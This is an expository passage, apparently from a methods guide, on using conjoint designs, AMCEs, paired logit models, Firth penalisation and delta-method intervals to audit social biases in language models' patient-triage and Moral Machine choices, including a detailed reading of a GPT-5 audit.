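An AMCE depends on how often each level appears, as the earlier example of group and dependents showed. *Experimental Design and Statistical Inference for Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2019) illustrates this with the effect of a political candidate's gender, averaged over four combinations of party and position on abortion. If all combinations are equally likely, each has a weight of 0.25. In a more realistic population, Democrats who support abortion rights might have a weight of 0.45, Republicans who oppose them 0.53, and the other two combinations 0.01 each. The uniform average therefore gives half its weight to candidates who make up 2% of that population.

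In a linear model with two-way interactions, the difference between gender's average effect in the experiment and in the population is a sum over the levels of the other attributes. Each level adds its interaction with gender times the difference between its frequency in the experiment and in the population.

The invented triage model has no interactions in its score, but its AMCEs still depend on the distribution. If the two patients in every dilemma had equal chances of survival, the AMCE of group B would be 6.7 points instead of 4.8. If survival chances were always either 20% or 80%, it would be about 4. The coefficient is 0.30 in all three cases, but the share of close decisions changes, and adding 0.30 to the score affects the probability most when a decision is close. This is another reason audits that hold prognosis equal, like Gandhi and Balas's, will tend to find larger AMCEs for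 social attributes. Hainmueller and colleagues ask researchers to state and justify the distribution they used.

### Ranking attributes by importance

Many conjoint studies report a percentage importance for each attribute. *Willingness to Pay for Implementation of an Environmentally Friendly Pharmaceutical Policy* gives the usual formula, which divides the gap between an attribute's highest- and lowest-scoring levels by the sum of these gaps for all attributes. In the bed experiment the gaps are 3.0 for survival, 0.8 for age, 0.3 for group, 0.2 for dependents and 0 for gender. They add up to 4.3, so survival has an importance of 70%, age 19%, group 7% and dependents 5%.

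With the narrow survival range considered earlier, 48% to 52%, the gap for survival would be 0.2 and the total 1.5. The coefficients would be the same, but group would have an importance of 20% and survival 13%. *Factors influencing oncologists' decisions for germline BRCA testing and adjuvant therapy selection* uses the more careful term "conditional relative importance". The ranking depends on the levels used, so a report of it should always list them.

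### When one model answers more consistently

Suppose a second language model has coefficients exactly twice as large, with 0.10 per survival point, −0.04 per year of age, 0.20 per dependent, 0.60 for group B and 1.00 for being listed first. It has the same priorities as the first model, but its choices follow them more consistently. The group B label offsets a six-point survival gap in both models, because the coefficients for group and survival have both doubled. In the worked pair, the second model's score is −0.40, and it chooses the first man 40% of the time instead of 45%.

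The size of the coefficients can be estimated from choices only relative to the random error, because doubling both would leave every choice unchanged. This is the *scale problem*. As *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains, the usual solution is to fix the scale of the error and estimate the coefficients. A language model whose choices are less random therefore gets larger coefficients. *Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) uses a model of consumer choice in which a separate variable for consistency changes all the attribute weights at once.

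For language models, one source of the difference is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the answer is a single token, such as "1" or "2", and the model doesn't reason first, halving the temperature doubles the log odds between the two answers, and therefore every coefficient in the paired logit model. An audit that ran one model at a temperature of 1 and another at 0.5 could report a difference in bias that came entirely from this setting.

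Unexplained variation, by contrast, pulls coefficients towards zero. In a simulation in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026), a coefficient with a true value of 0.5 was estimated at 0.185 in one setting because the estimation used less information about the choices. The trade-offs between attributes remained identifiable. Leaving out the position term would also pull the other coefficients slightly towards zero.

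*logitr* (2022), which describes software for fitting choice models, warns against directly comparing coefficients from different data sets for this reason. Ratios of coefficients avoid the problem because the scale cancels out, but AMCEs avoid it only in part. Doubling all the coefficients in the bed experiment raises the AMCE of group B from 4.8 to 5.9 points. The higher figure correctly describes how often the label changes the outcome, but the increase isn't evidence that the second model gives more weight to group relative to survival.

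### When the logit fit breaks down

A very consistent model can make the coefficients impossible to estimate. Suppose that in 100 dilemmas the patients differ only by 20 percentage points in survival chance, and the model always picks the patient more likely to survive. Ignoring the position term, the probability of 100 such choices is 51% with a coefficient of 0.25 per point and 99.5% with a coefficient of 0.50, and it keeps rising as the coefficient grows. The maximum likelihood estimate is the coefficient that makes the observed choices most probable, so here there is no finite estimate.

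Statisticians call this *separation*. According to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, finite estimates exist only if no linear combination of the predictors separates the two outcomes. Strong effects and small samples both make separation more likely. GPT-4's choices came close to separation in Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment, where it almost categorically rejected applicants who had once entered the United States without authorisation. GPT-3.5 was 34.7% less likely to choose these applicants, other things equal.

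Software may still print a finite coefficient. According to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization*, that number depends on when the program stops searching, and its standard error grows towards infinity. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* adds that checking whether the program converged often fails to detect the problem. A researcher should therefore look for attributes that decide every pair in which they differ, and for implausibly large coefficients.

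*Penalised estimation* makes the answer finite by adding a term that counts against extreme coefficients. The most common version is Firth's. *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery* writes it as:

penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log |I|

Here |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about the coefficients. As the coefficients grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, |I| approaches zero, and its logarithm becomes a larger penalty.

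In the example with 100 identical choices, Firth's method adds half a choice to each side. The odds become 100.5 to 0.5, or 201, and the coefficient is log(201) / 20, about 0.27 per survival point. With 1,000 identical choices, it would be 0.38. Because the estimate still grows with the sample size, it doesn't precisely measure how much survival counts. The study of hip fractures also used profile likelihood intervals where possible, because the standard Wald intervals can be unreliable with sparse data.

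*Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* found that Firth's penalty pulls the average predicted probability towards 50%, because it also penalises the constant. In a paired logit model the constant is the position term, so Firth's penalty can understate the advantage of being listed first. The article recommends a log-F penalty, which does not penalise the constant.

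Another option is to collect more data until the separation disappears. *Bring More Data!* found that this worked adequately but was less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original sample. With a language model it may not work at all, because a model that follows a rule without exception will separate the data however many dilemmas it answers. New dilemmas with smaller survival gaps are more useful, because the model's choices may be less consistent there.

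Separation does not affect the comparison of win rates. The model that uses group only to break ties has no finite logit coefficient for group, but the AMCE for group is still 12.5 points. The AMCE depends on how often ties occur, so it would be 6.25 points with eight equally likely survival levels instead of four.

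## What carries over from the Moral Machine experiment

The best-known experiment to estimate AMCEs for life-and-death choices is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom the car should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

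The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or old, high or low status, fit or large, female or male. The others were whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. People most strongly preferred to spare humans, larger groups and the young. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones (an AMCE of 0.49). People had weaker preferences for women over men and executives over homeless people.

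Awad and colleagues then estimated the nine AMCEs separately for 130 countries, which fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. They also measured the distance between each country's nine AMCEs and those of the United States. This distance tended to be larger for countries that were culturally more different from the United States (a correlation of 0.49). They used it only to describe differences between countries and did not treat any country's answers as correct.

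### From people to language models

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text. A program generated 50,000 scenarios, each with a Case 1 and a Case 2, and the prompt asked which case was better for autonomous driving. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 received all of them and GPT-4 received 10,000. Takemoto estimated nine AMCEs for each model and combined them into one score, the Euclidean distance from the human AMCEs:

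D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had AMCEs closest to the human ones, and PaLM 2's were furthest from them. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group, but when Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that fewer people would die.

In a later and larger study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models on 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. The models' distances from human preferences ranged from 0.6 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for the small Gemma 2 models. Newer versions were not reliably closer to people. For example, the distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

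*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) compared 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Most were given 10,000 scenarios, and those that reason at length before answering were given 5,000. The distance between a model's AMCEs and the human AMCEs fell with model size S in proportion to S^−0.10. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human AMCEs, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation in distance between models (R² = 0.50), although the sizes of the proprietary models were estimates.

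Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. The fitted coefficients imply that it reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the analysis could have missed a slow trend.

### The randomised design carries over

The AMCE requires no assumption about how the chooser reasons, so researchers can estimate it the same way for a person, a car simulator or a language model making hospital triage choices. The corrections for excluded combinations of attributes carry over too. For example, passengers can't jaywalk, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without crossing signals.

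The Moral Machine's way of pairing characters is less suitable for triage. Its scenarios used minimal overlap, meaning that the two groups always differed on the attribute being tested, so women always faced men and younger characters faced older ones. Awad and colleagues expected that adding pairs of similar groups, such as men against men, would halve the effects of five of the six character attributes. The bed experiment includes such pairs, so its AMCEs are not directly comparable with the Moral Machine's.

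The Moral Machine also tested the character attributes mostly one at a time. In a gender scenario, each woman faced a man of the same type, such as a female athlete against a male athlete, and both groups were the same size. In an age scenario, each pair had the same gender. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, only the completely random one could set an old woman against a young man. This design detects each preference well but shows little about which one prevails when two conflict. In the bed experiment, survival chance and group often favor different patients.

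The wording of the question may matter even more. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave models 6,500 scenarios in ten languages, using the Moral Machine website's descriptions. They told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose scenario 1 or 2. Llama 3 70B tended to spare pets over humans, fewer people over more, and low-status people over high-status people. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, the same model favoured humans and larger groups, as people do.

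Vida and colleagues found a similar reversal for GPT-3.5 and suspected that the difference in prompts caused it, but did not test this. Most of Llama's clear preferences were the opposite of the human ones, so it may have been naming the group to save while the researchers read its answer as the group to hit. Asking who should get the bed leaves less room for this confusion. If it still happened, the pairs in which patients differ only in survival chance would reveal it.

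### The human average is not a standard of correctness

Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy. Their participants were volunteers, mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. The participants' preference for sparing the young conflicts with a 2017 rule from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age. A model that followed this rule would be further from the human average than one that favored the young as strongly as the participants did.

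The human AMCE for high over low status is about 0.3, so a model that ignores status differs from people by about 0.3 on that attribute. A hospital that scored triage models by this difference would mark a model down for treating an executive and a homeless patient alike.

Human preferences also vary between countries, so models have no single average to match. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) adapted three of the attributes to robots that must decide whom to help first. They used the Moral Machine results for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico to describe each country's preferences, explicitly not as a norm. Across 57,600 decisions by four models, the differences in the models' choices between countries had almost no relation to the differences in people's preferences (a rank correlation of 0.086). This is evidence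 that the models don't track local preferences, but it doesn't show whether they should.

### One model is not a crowd

A human AMCE averages over people who disagree. Suppose 80% of people always save the larger group and 20% always save the smaller one. The AMCE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although each individual's AMCE is either 1 or −1.

GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans and larger groups were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe such preferences as excessive. But one person who always saves the larger group would have an AMCE of 1 for group size, so GPT-4 may be no more extreme than many of the individuals included in the human average.

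Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for asking many people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave nearly the same answers each time, even at temperatures as high as 2.0. Its answers varied only by noise around one judgment, whereas people answered differently because they had different interpretations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model correctly described a 70–30 split between two answers, but gave the more common answer all 200 times when asked for one answer at a time. In Ng and Kasneci's experiment, all or nearly all of the 100 repeated answers were the same in about half of the conditions.

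Researchers have also tried assigning a model a different persona for each answer, a method called silicon sampling. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the resulting answers varied less than people's on every survey question. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether the simulated people gave realistic combinations of answers, and in the main tests every model did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently. Hung and colleagues found that simulated participants in conjoint experiments reproduced differences between subgroups poorly. They add that even the agreement with people's average answers may partly come from models recalling the published results.

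The margin of error has a different meaning for a language model than it had in the Moral Machine experiment. Awad and colleagues treated their respondents as a sample from a population and adjusted the standard errors because answers from the same person are correlated. If a researcher collects 10,000 answers from one language model, a narrow margin of error means the estimate is precise for that model and prompt, but not that it holds for other models or wordings or matches what the public would choose.

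### A traffic dilemma has no prognosis

In the Moral Machine, every character either dies or survives with certainty. The closest thing to a graded benefit is the number of characters, since one group can have up to four more than the other. No scenario includes a 40% or 60% chance of survival, or a treatment that helps one person more than another. Like a label swap, the experiment therefore can't measure how much medical benefit would offset a social preference.

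Social preferences measured in traffic dilemmas may not hold in a hospital. Ng and Kasneci asked GPT-4o whether a robot should give a rehabilitation session to a chief executive or a homeless patient. In 9 of the 16 combinations of language and prompt, it chose the homeless patient every time. When asked whether to rebook a celebrity's ticket or an ordinary traveller's, it chose the celebrity every time in 14 of the 16. The higher-status person was always option A, which may have affected the results, but a fixed preference for one position can't explain why the model's choices differed between the two scenarios.

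Even in a medical setting, a model's choice is hard to interpret if the prompt doesn't state each patient's prognosis. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and other health problems. One patient might be 30, have one drink a month and have no other major health problems, while the other is 70, has five drinks a day and has skin cancer in remission. The example prompts give these relevant facts but never state how likely the transplant is to succeed. A model that picks the younger patient might be favouring youth or predicting a better outcome from the transplant.

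*Same Facts, Different Updates* adds the missing quantity, each patient's probability of successful treatment. A successful treatment gives a patient about 20 years of healthy life, so a 10-percentage-point difference in that probability is worth about two healthy years.

### How one distance hides a group effect

Suppose a panel of people answers the dilemmas in the bed experiment. The table compares their AMCEs, in percentage points, with those of two language models. Model M is the invented model from the previous section, and Model N is new.

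| Change in one patient | Panel | Model M | Model N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +40 | +50.6 | +40 |
| Age 70 instead of 30 | −20 | −12.9 | −20 |
| Two dependents instead of none | +10 | +3.2 | +10 |
| Group B instead of group A | 0 | +4.8 | +12 |
| Woman instead of man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the panel | | 15.2 | 12.0 |

Model N is closer to the panel, although its group effect is two and a half times as large as Model M's. Its other effects match the panel's, while Model M gives more weight than the panel to survival and less to age and dependents. Without its group effect, Model M's distance from the panel would only fall from 15.2 to 14.5. The distance also doesn't account for direction, so Model N would get the same score if it disadvantaged group B by 12 points.

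The same thing happens with real models. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's results, the GPT-4 family was closest to people, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8, but its AMCE for sparing women over men was 0.4, compared with 0.1 for people. Most GPT-4o models matched the human figure on gender but had distances of 0.9 to 1.0, partly because they had a stronger preference than people do for sparing law-abiding pedestrians and a weaker one for sparing the young. Someone choosing between the two families by distance would pick the one with the larger gender effect.

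A model can get a fairly good score by answering at random. Its AMCEs would all be zero, and its distance from the rounded human values would be roughly 1.1. The median distance for the open models in the 2024 study was 1.2, so a typical one was no closer to human preferences than random answers would be. Vida and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related measure, on which lower is also closer. Three models with no significant preferences scored between 0.32 and 0.34, two with mild preferences scored 0.37 and 0.39, and Llama 3 70B, which had the strongest preferences, scored 0.67.

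### What a triage audit should change

A triage audit can keep the random draws and the AMCE, but it should add clinical attributes with several levels, such as the four survival chances in the bed experiment. It should also report each effect separately, with its sign and margin of error, so that agreement on survival can't make up for a group effect.

Each effect then needs its own standard, which the researchers should state before they see the results. The standard might come from a hospital's allocation policy or from discrimination law. Here is what one hospital might choose, applied to Model M:

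| Attribute | Standard | AMCE, in percentage points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of survival | A better chance raises priority | +50.6 | Meets it |
| Age | No more than 2 points either way | −12.9 | Fails |
| Dependents | No more than 2 points either way | +3.2 | Fails |
| Group | No more than 1 point either way | +4.8 | Fails |
| Gender | No more than 1 point either way | 0 | Meets it |

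Another hospital might want to give younger patients some priority because they have more years of life to lose. It could accept the same age effect of −12.9 points but reject the model because of its group effect.

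## A full factorial audit of 30,618 choices

Gandhi and Balas's audit, published in August 2026, has much the same form as the bed experiment. On 8 October 2025 they had a language model choose between two patients 30,618 times, varying eight attributes independently. The model was gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that developers could query directly.

### Seven resources and eight attributes

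Each of the seven vignettes had a different scarce resource:

- a slot with a hospital's complex care team
- admission to a home monitoring programme
- a place on an intensive social work caseload
- an earlier appointment at a specialist clinic
- fast-track access to behavioural health services
- a grant for rehabilitation technology
- financial support from a hospital foundation

None of these immediately determines whether someone lives, and a patient's social circumstances could seem relevant to some, such as social work and financial support. The system prompt therefore stated that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had to choose one patient and give each a priority score from 0 to 100.

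| Attribute | Reference level | Other levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 60 | 30, 90 |
| Gender | Man | Woman, non-binary |
| Race | White | Black, Asian, Indigenous |
| Appearance | Casual | Professional, dishevelled |
| Occupation | Hourly service work | Unemployed, high-status professional |
| Connection to the institution | None | Knows someone, friend of a leader |
| Public visibility | Unknown | Locally known, large following |
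| Donations | None | Small and recurring, major |

Seven attributes with three levels and one with four make 3⁷ × 4 = 8,748 profiles. Each profile was used once per vignette, so all levels of an attribute were equally common and each of the seven vignettes had 4,374 pairs. Two profiles paired at random differ on five or six attributes on average, so separating the effects requires a regression.

### A separate coefficient for each position

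The paired logit model for the bed experiment assumes that an attribute counts equally whether the patient who has it comes first or second. Gandhi and Balas dropped this assumption and fitted:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + Σ bₖxₖ + Σ cₖzₖ

p is the probability that the model chooses the first-listed patient, and a is the position effect, which can differ between vignettes. The variable xₖ is 1 if the first patient has level k, and zₖ is 1 if the second patient has it. The table has 17 non-reference levels, so the equation has 17 b coefficients and 17 c coefficients.

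If attributes counted equally in both positions, each c would be the exact negative of its b. The version with separate coefficients fitted far better (a likelihood-ratio χ² of 1,017.5 with 17 degrees of freedom), and 13 of the 17 levels counted significantly more in one position than in the other. The researchers calculated each level's odds ratio by averaging its two coefficients as (b − c) / 2 and exponentiating the result.

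### The effects

The percentage points below are changes from 50%, the chance of winning against an identical patient when each comes first half the time.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Chance of winning, in percentage points | Priority score, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous instead of White | 16.48 | +30.7 | +16.9 |
| Black instead of White | 8.07 | +16.3 | +12.9 |
| Asian instead of White | 4.83 | +12.8 | +9.3 |
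| Non-binary person instead of man | 3.72 | +10.0 | +8.2 |
| Woman instead of man | 2.35 | +6.8 | +6.1 |
| Age 90 instead of 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 | −5.1 |
| Friend of a leader instead of no connection | 0.12 | −19.4 | −13.2 |
| Major donor instead of non-donor | 0.09 | −18.0 | −16.3 |
| High-status job instead of service work | 0.06 | −19.5 | −16.7 |

These effects are very large. For comparison, the invented group effect in the bed experiment has an odds ratio of 1.35. Sampling error can't explain them, since the 95% confidence interval for Indigenous patients runs from 14.85 to 18.28. All of the 17 comparisons except age 30 against age 60 were significant after correction for multiple tests.

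The model penalised all five high-status jobs in the prompts, from chief executives (an odds ratio of 0.043) to surgeons (0.095), whereas human hospitals often give donors and well-connected patients preferential treatment. But it didn't always favour the worse-off patient. Looking dishevelled nearly doubled a patient's odds of being chosen, while being unemployed lowered them by about a third compared with service work.

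The size of the effects depended on the resource. The odds ratio for Black patients ranged from 5.82 for the specialist appointment to 14.17 for behavioural health. For women it ranged from 1.54 for social work to 3.53 for financial support. A high-status job counted most against patients in the financial support vignette, with an odds ratio of 0.014. Gandhi and Balas suggest that the model may have inferred that executives needed the money less, despite being told that need was equal. That explanation fits the specialist appointment less well, because money has no obvious relevance there and race still had a large effect.

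### Why an odds ratio of 16.5 becomes 30.7 points

If order had no influence, the odds of an Indigenous patient being chosen over an otherwise identical White patient would be 16.5 to 1. That is a 94% chance, or 44 percentage points above 50%. The reported figure is 80.7%, or 30.7 points above.

The difference comes from the model's strong preference for the patient listed first, whom it chose in 76.6% of all dilemmas. The rate ranged from 61.2% to 87.4% across the vignettes. Because the patient listed first is already chosen most of the time, no attribute can raise that patient's rate much.

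A position effect of 76.6% is still too weak to explain the reported 80.7%, because it would give an average of 90.8%. But that rate comes from pairs that mostly differed on several attributes, which often outweighed the order. Order should have more influence when two patients are identical, because nothing else distinguishes them. The 80.7% fits if the first of two identical patients is chosen about 91% of the time, or at odds of 10.1 to 1.

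For an Indigenous patient listed first, the odds are then 10.1 × 16.5, or about 166 to 1. For one listed second, they are 16.5 / 10.1, or about 1.6 to 1:

| Patient, against a White competitor alike in everything else | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 91.0% | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| Indigenous | 99.4% | 62.0% | 80.7% |
| Gain, in percentage points | +8.4 | +53.0 | +30.7 |

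Nearly all of the gain comes from the dilemmas in which the Indigenous patient appears second. By comparison, the invented model in the bed experiment chooses the first of two identical patients only 62% of the time.

This calculation uses one position effect for all seven vignettes and assumes that race counts equally in both positions. The result for high-status jobs shows that it is only approximate. An odds ratio of 0.064 is as strong as one of 15.6 in the other direction, so a high-status job should lower a patient's chance of being chosen by about as much as being Indigenous raises it, or roughly 30 points, but the reported drop is 19.5. Working backwards from that drop gives the first of two identical patients a 96% chance of being chosen, instead of 91%.

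This mismatch must come from the separate coefficients for the two positions, because differences between vignettes would affect a gain and an equally strong loss in the same way. A helpful attribute changes the outcome mainly when the patient is second and would otherwise lose, and a harmful one mainly when the patient is first and would otherwise win. The percentage points therefore depend mostly on the coefficient for one position, while the odds ratio weights both equally.

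The priority scores support the ranking from the odds ratios. Being Indigenous adds 16.9 points, and having a high-status job subtracts 16.7. In both measures, being a major donor also counts more heavily against a patient than being a leader's friend, although the friend loses slightly more in percentage points. The odds ratios are the better guide for ranking attributes by strength. The percentage points describe what would happen to patients if a hospital used this model with this prompt and listed patients in random order.

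Even so, the percentage points are predictions from the fitted equation. The audit excluded pairs that differed in only one attribute, so the model never chose between an Indigenous and a White patient who were otherwise the same. (Random pairing would have produced only about 60 single-difference pairs anyway.) The percentage points also aren't AMCEs, which would average over competitors of every race, age and occupation.

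### The repeat tests

To see how much of this was chance, the researchers also repeated identical prompts 30 times in each vignette at a temperature of 1.0. The answers matched the most common one 92.9% of the time. They never varied in four vignettes, and agreement in the other three ranged from 76.7% to 90.0%.

The model's choices were fairly stable, but a position effect alone could produce that stability, since a model that always picked the first patient would have scored 100%. The priority scores were less stable, with a standard deviation that averaged about a fifth of the mean. Within a single answer, though, the chosen patient had the higher score in 95.1% of dilemmas.

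### One model on one day

gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, so another team could send the same prompts today and get answers from a different model. No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from audits of different questions.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 social and demographic labels. Its decisions varied with the label at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o. GPT-5's sensitivity to labels therefore extends beyond forced choices between two patients.

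Other models also favor Black patients, but much less strongly. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. Five models with publicly available weights gave the Black and White versions different triage levels in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons. When the levels differed, the models usually rated the Black patient as more urgent (99 cases to 11 for Llama, 63 to 26 for Phi-4). After subtracting the cases that favored White patients, Black patients had a net advantage in about 3% to 7% of comparisons.

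Even that mostly disappears in pain treatment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this main panel was significant after correction across the whole set. The few differences that survived correction within a single model favoured Black patients. The evidence against bias is strong for pain ratings, because the data rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker for strong opioids, because the first experiment couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

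Social disadvantage can also lower a patient's priority. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in which three open models chose which of two real emergency patients of similar initial severity to prioritise. Mentioning frequent emergency visits or past psychiatric emergencies made the models more likely to pass over patients who were at higher risk of getting worse. GPT-5's preference for dishevelled patients over casually dressed ones may therefore not extend to other signs of hardship, or to other models.

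### No option to call a tie

The model had to pick one patient even though the prompt gave it no medical reason to prefer one. Doctors in that position might draw lots. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that language models mostly chose a random draw between two patients when offered one.

Evidence from hiring suggests that forcing models to choose could strongly affect the results. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons when allowed to. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the first candidate. The forced choices also showed apparently severe discrimination, with one selection rate only 0.39 times the other, which disappeared when ties were allowed.

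When a model is forced to choose, almost any detail can decide the choice. *KillBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company White Circle, gave 15 models scenarios about whom to kill or save, in which they had to select one of four people who differed in a single attribute. Every model showed significant preferences, and people without a phone were among the most frequent targets. A preference about phones is hard to interpret as a considered view about whose life matters more.

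Newer models that were allowed to rank cases as tied showed no clear racial preference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models sets of four applications or emergency cases to rank. The models tied all four every time when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the four also differed in quality, the models ranked them, but there was still no significant group effect. But names are a weaker signal than the explicit labels in the GPT-5 audit, and the triage test could have missed a shift of up to 0.23 places in a ranking of four.

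A tie option can also hide a preference. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models distribute charitable aid. When appeals differed only in the claimant's name, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. Bias was several times greater when the test was disguised, though still small overall. An audit that allowed ties between medically equal patients might therefore show no bias in a model that favours one group when the patients' conditions differ.

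The Manhattan Institute's experiments forced models to choose between cases that did differ. Twenty models read two patients' notes and chose one for an organ transplant or for priority treatment, and the researcher then swapped the gender labels and asked again. Neither medical scenario showed a significant gender gap. Across all twelve scenarios with a desirable outcome, including jobs and loans, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. They chose White candidates slightly less often than others (a Cramér's V of 0.035, where 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum).

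Forcing a choice therefore doesn't by itself produce effects as large as GPT-5's. Much of their size probably comes from forcing a choice between medically equal patients, as Gandhi and Balas suspect. A test of this would keep the same model and labels, and vary both whether ties are allowed and whether the patients' prognoses differ.

### Main effects and no weight for prognosis

The regression estimates one average effect for each level of each attribute and assumes that these effects add up on the log-odds scale. For an Indigenous patient with a high-status job, the combined odds ratio is 16.48 × 0.064, or about 1.05. The equation therefore predicts that this patient and an otherwise identical White service worker are about equally likely to be chosen when their order is random. But race might determine the language model's choice whatever the job, or have no effect once a patient is an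 executive. The full factorial design includes the profiles needed to test these possibilities, but the published analysis has no interactions between attributes.

Prognosis is a different matter. Because it never varied, no new analysis of these 30,618 answers could recover its weight.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* told four models, including GPT-5.2, that one patient had an 85% chance of successful treatment and the other had either an 82.5% or a 78.75% chance. Of the eight social attributes tested, income, minority background and caring for a relative or child shifted the models' recommendations most, and the ranking of these effects was broadly similar across the four models (average rank correlation of 0.78). Social labels can therefore influence a model even when one patient has a slightly better prognosis. But the gaps in prognosis were only 2.5 and 6.25 percentage points, so the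 experiment can't show whether the labels would still matter if one patient were far more likely to benefit.

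## Expressing a group effect in survival points

Dividing a group's coefficient by the survival coefficient converts the group effect into percentage points of survival chance, which mean more to a hospital than the raw coefficient. In the invented model for the bed experiment, each percentage point of survival chance adds 0.05 to a patient's score and being in group B adds 0.30. Being in group B therefore adds as much to the score as 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 percentage points of survival chance. A group B patient with a 54% chance of survival and an otherwise identical group A patient with a 60% chance have the same score, so they are equally likely to be chosen over any other patient.

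The same division gives a trade-off rate for the other attributes. Being ten years younger adds 0.20, which is worth 4 points, and having two dependents is also worth 4. These points can be added together. In one pair from the bed experiment, a 70-year-old man in group A with no dependents has a 60% chance of survival, and a 30-year-old woman in group B with two dependents has a 40% chance. Her age is worth 16 points and her dependents 4, which together cancel his 20-point lead. The 6 points for group B then make her the more likely choice, ignoring the order in which the vignette lists them.

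The more consistent model described earlier has coefficients twice as large but the same rate, because the scale cancels out. Unlike the AMCE of group B, the rate also doesn't depend on how survival chances vary among the patients.

However, the rate relies on the logit equation to interpolate, because the bed experiment only tests survival gaps of 0, 20, 40 and 60 points, never 6. A researcher can check the rate by adding dilemmas between a group B patient with a 54% chance of survival and an otherwise identical group A patient with a 60% chance. If the rate is right, the model should choose each patient about half the time, averaged over both orders of presentation.

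### The margin of error

Both coefficients are estimates, so the ratio has a margin of error that depends on both. Suppose that 1,000 dilemmas give a standard error of 0.11 for the group coefficient and 0.0034 for the survival coefficient, which is roughly what the bed experiment would produce. The *delta method* treats the ratio as a straight line close to the estimates. For a rate r = b / s, where b is the group coefficient and s the survival coefficient, it gives:

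SE(r) ≈ (1 / s) × √[ SE(b)² + r² × SE(s)² − 2r × Cov(b, s) ]

Cov(b, s), the covariance of the two estimates, is small enough to ignore here. Without it, the standard error of the rate is 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.4. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the group coefficient.

*Fieller's method* gives an interval containing every rate r for which b − r × s is not significantly different from zero. It doesn't need the straight-line approximation. Here the interval runs from 1.7 to 10.5, almost the same as the delta method's.

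A *bootstrap* estimates the interval by resampling the data instead of using a formula. The researcher draws 1,000 dilemmas at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, then refits the equation and recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If the model answered each pair in both orders, the researcher should draw the two answers together, since they aren't independent.

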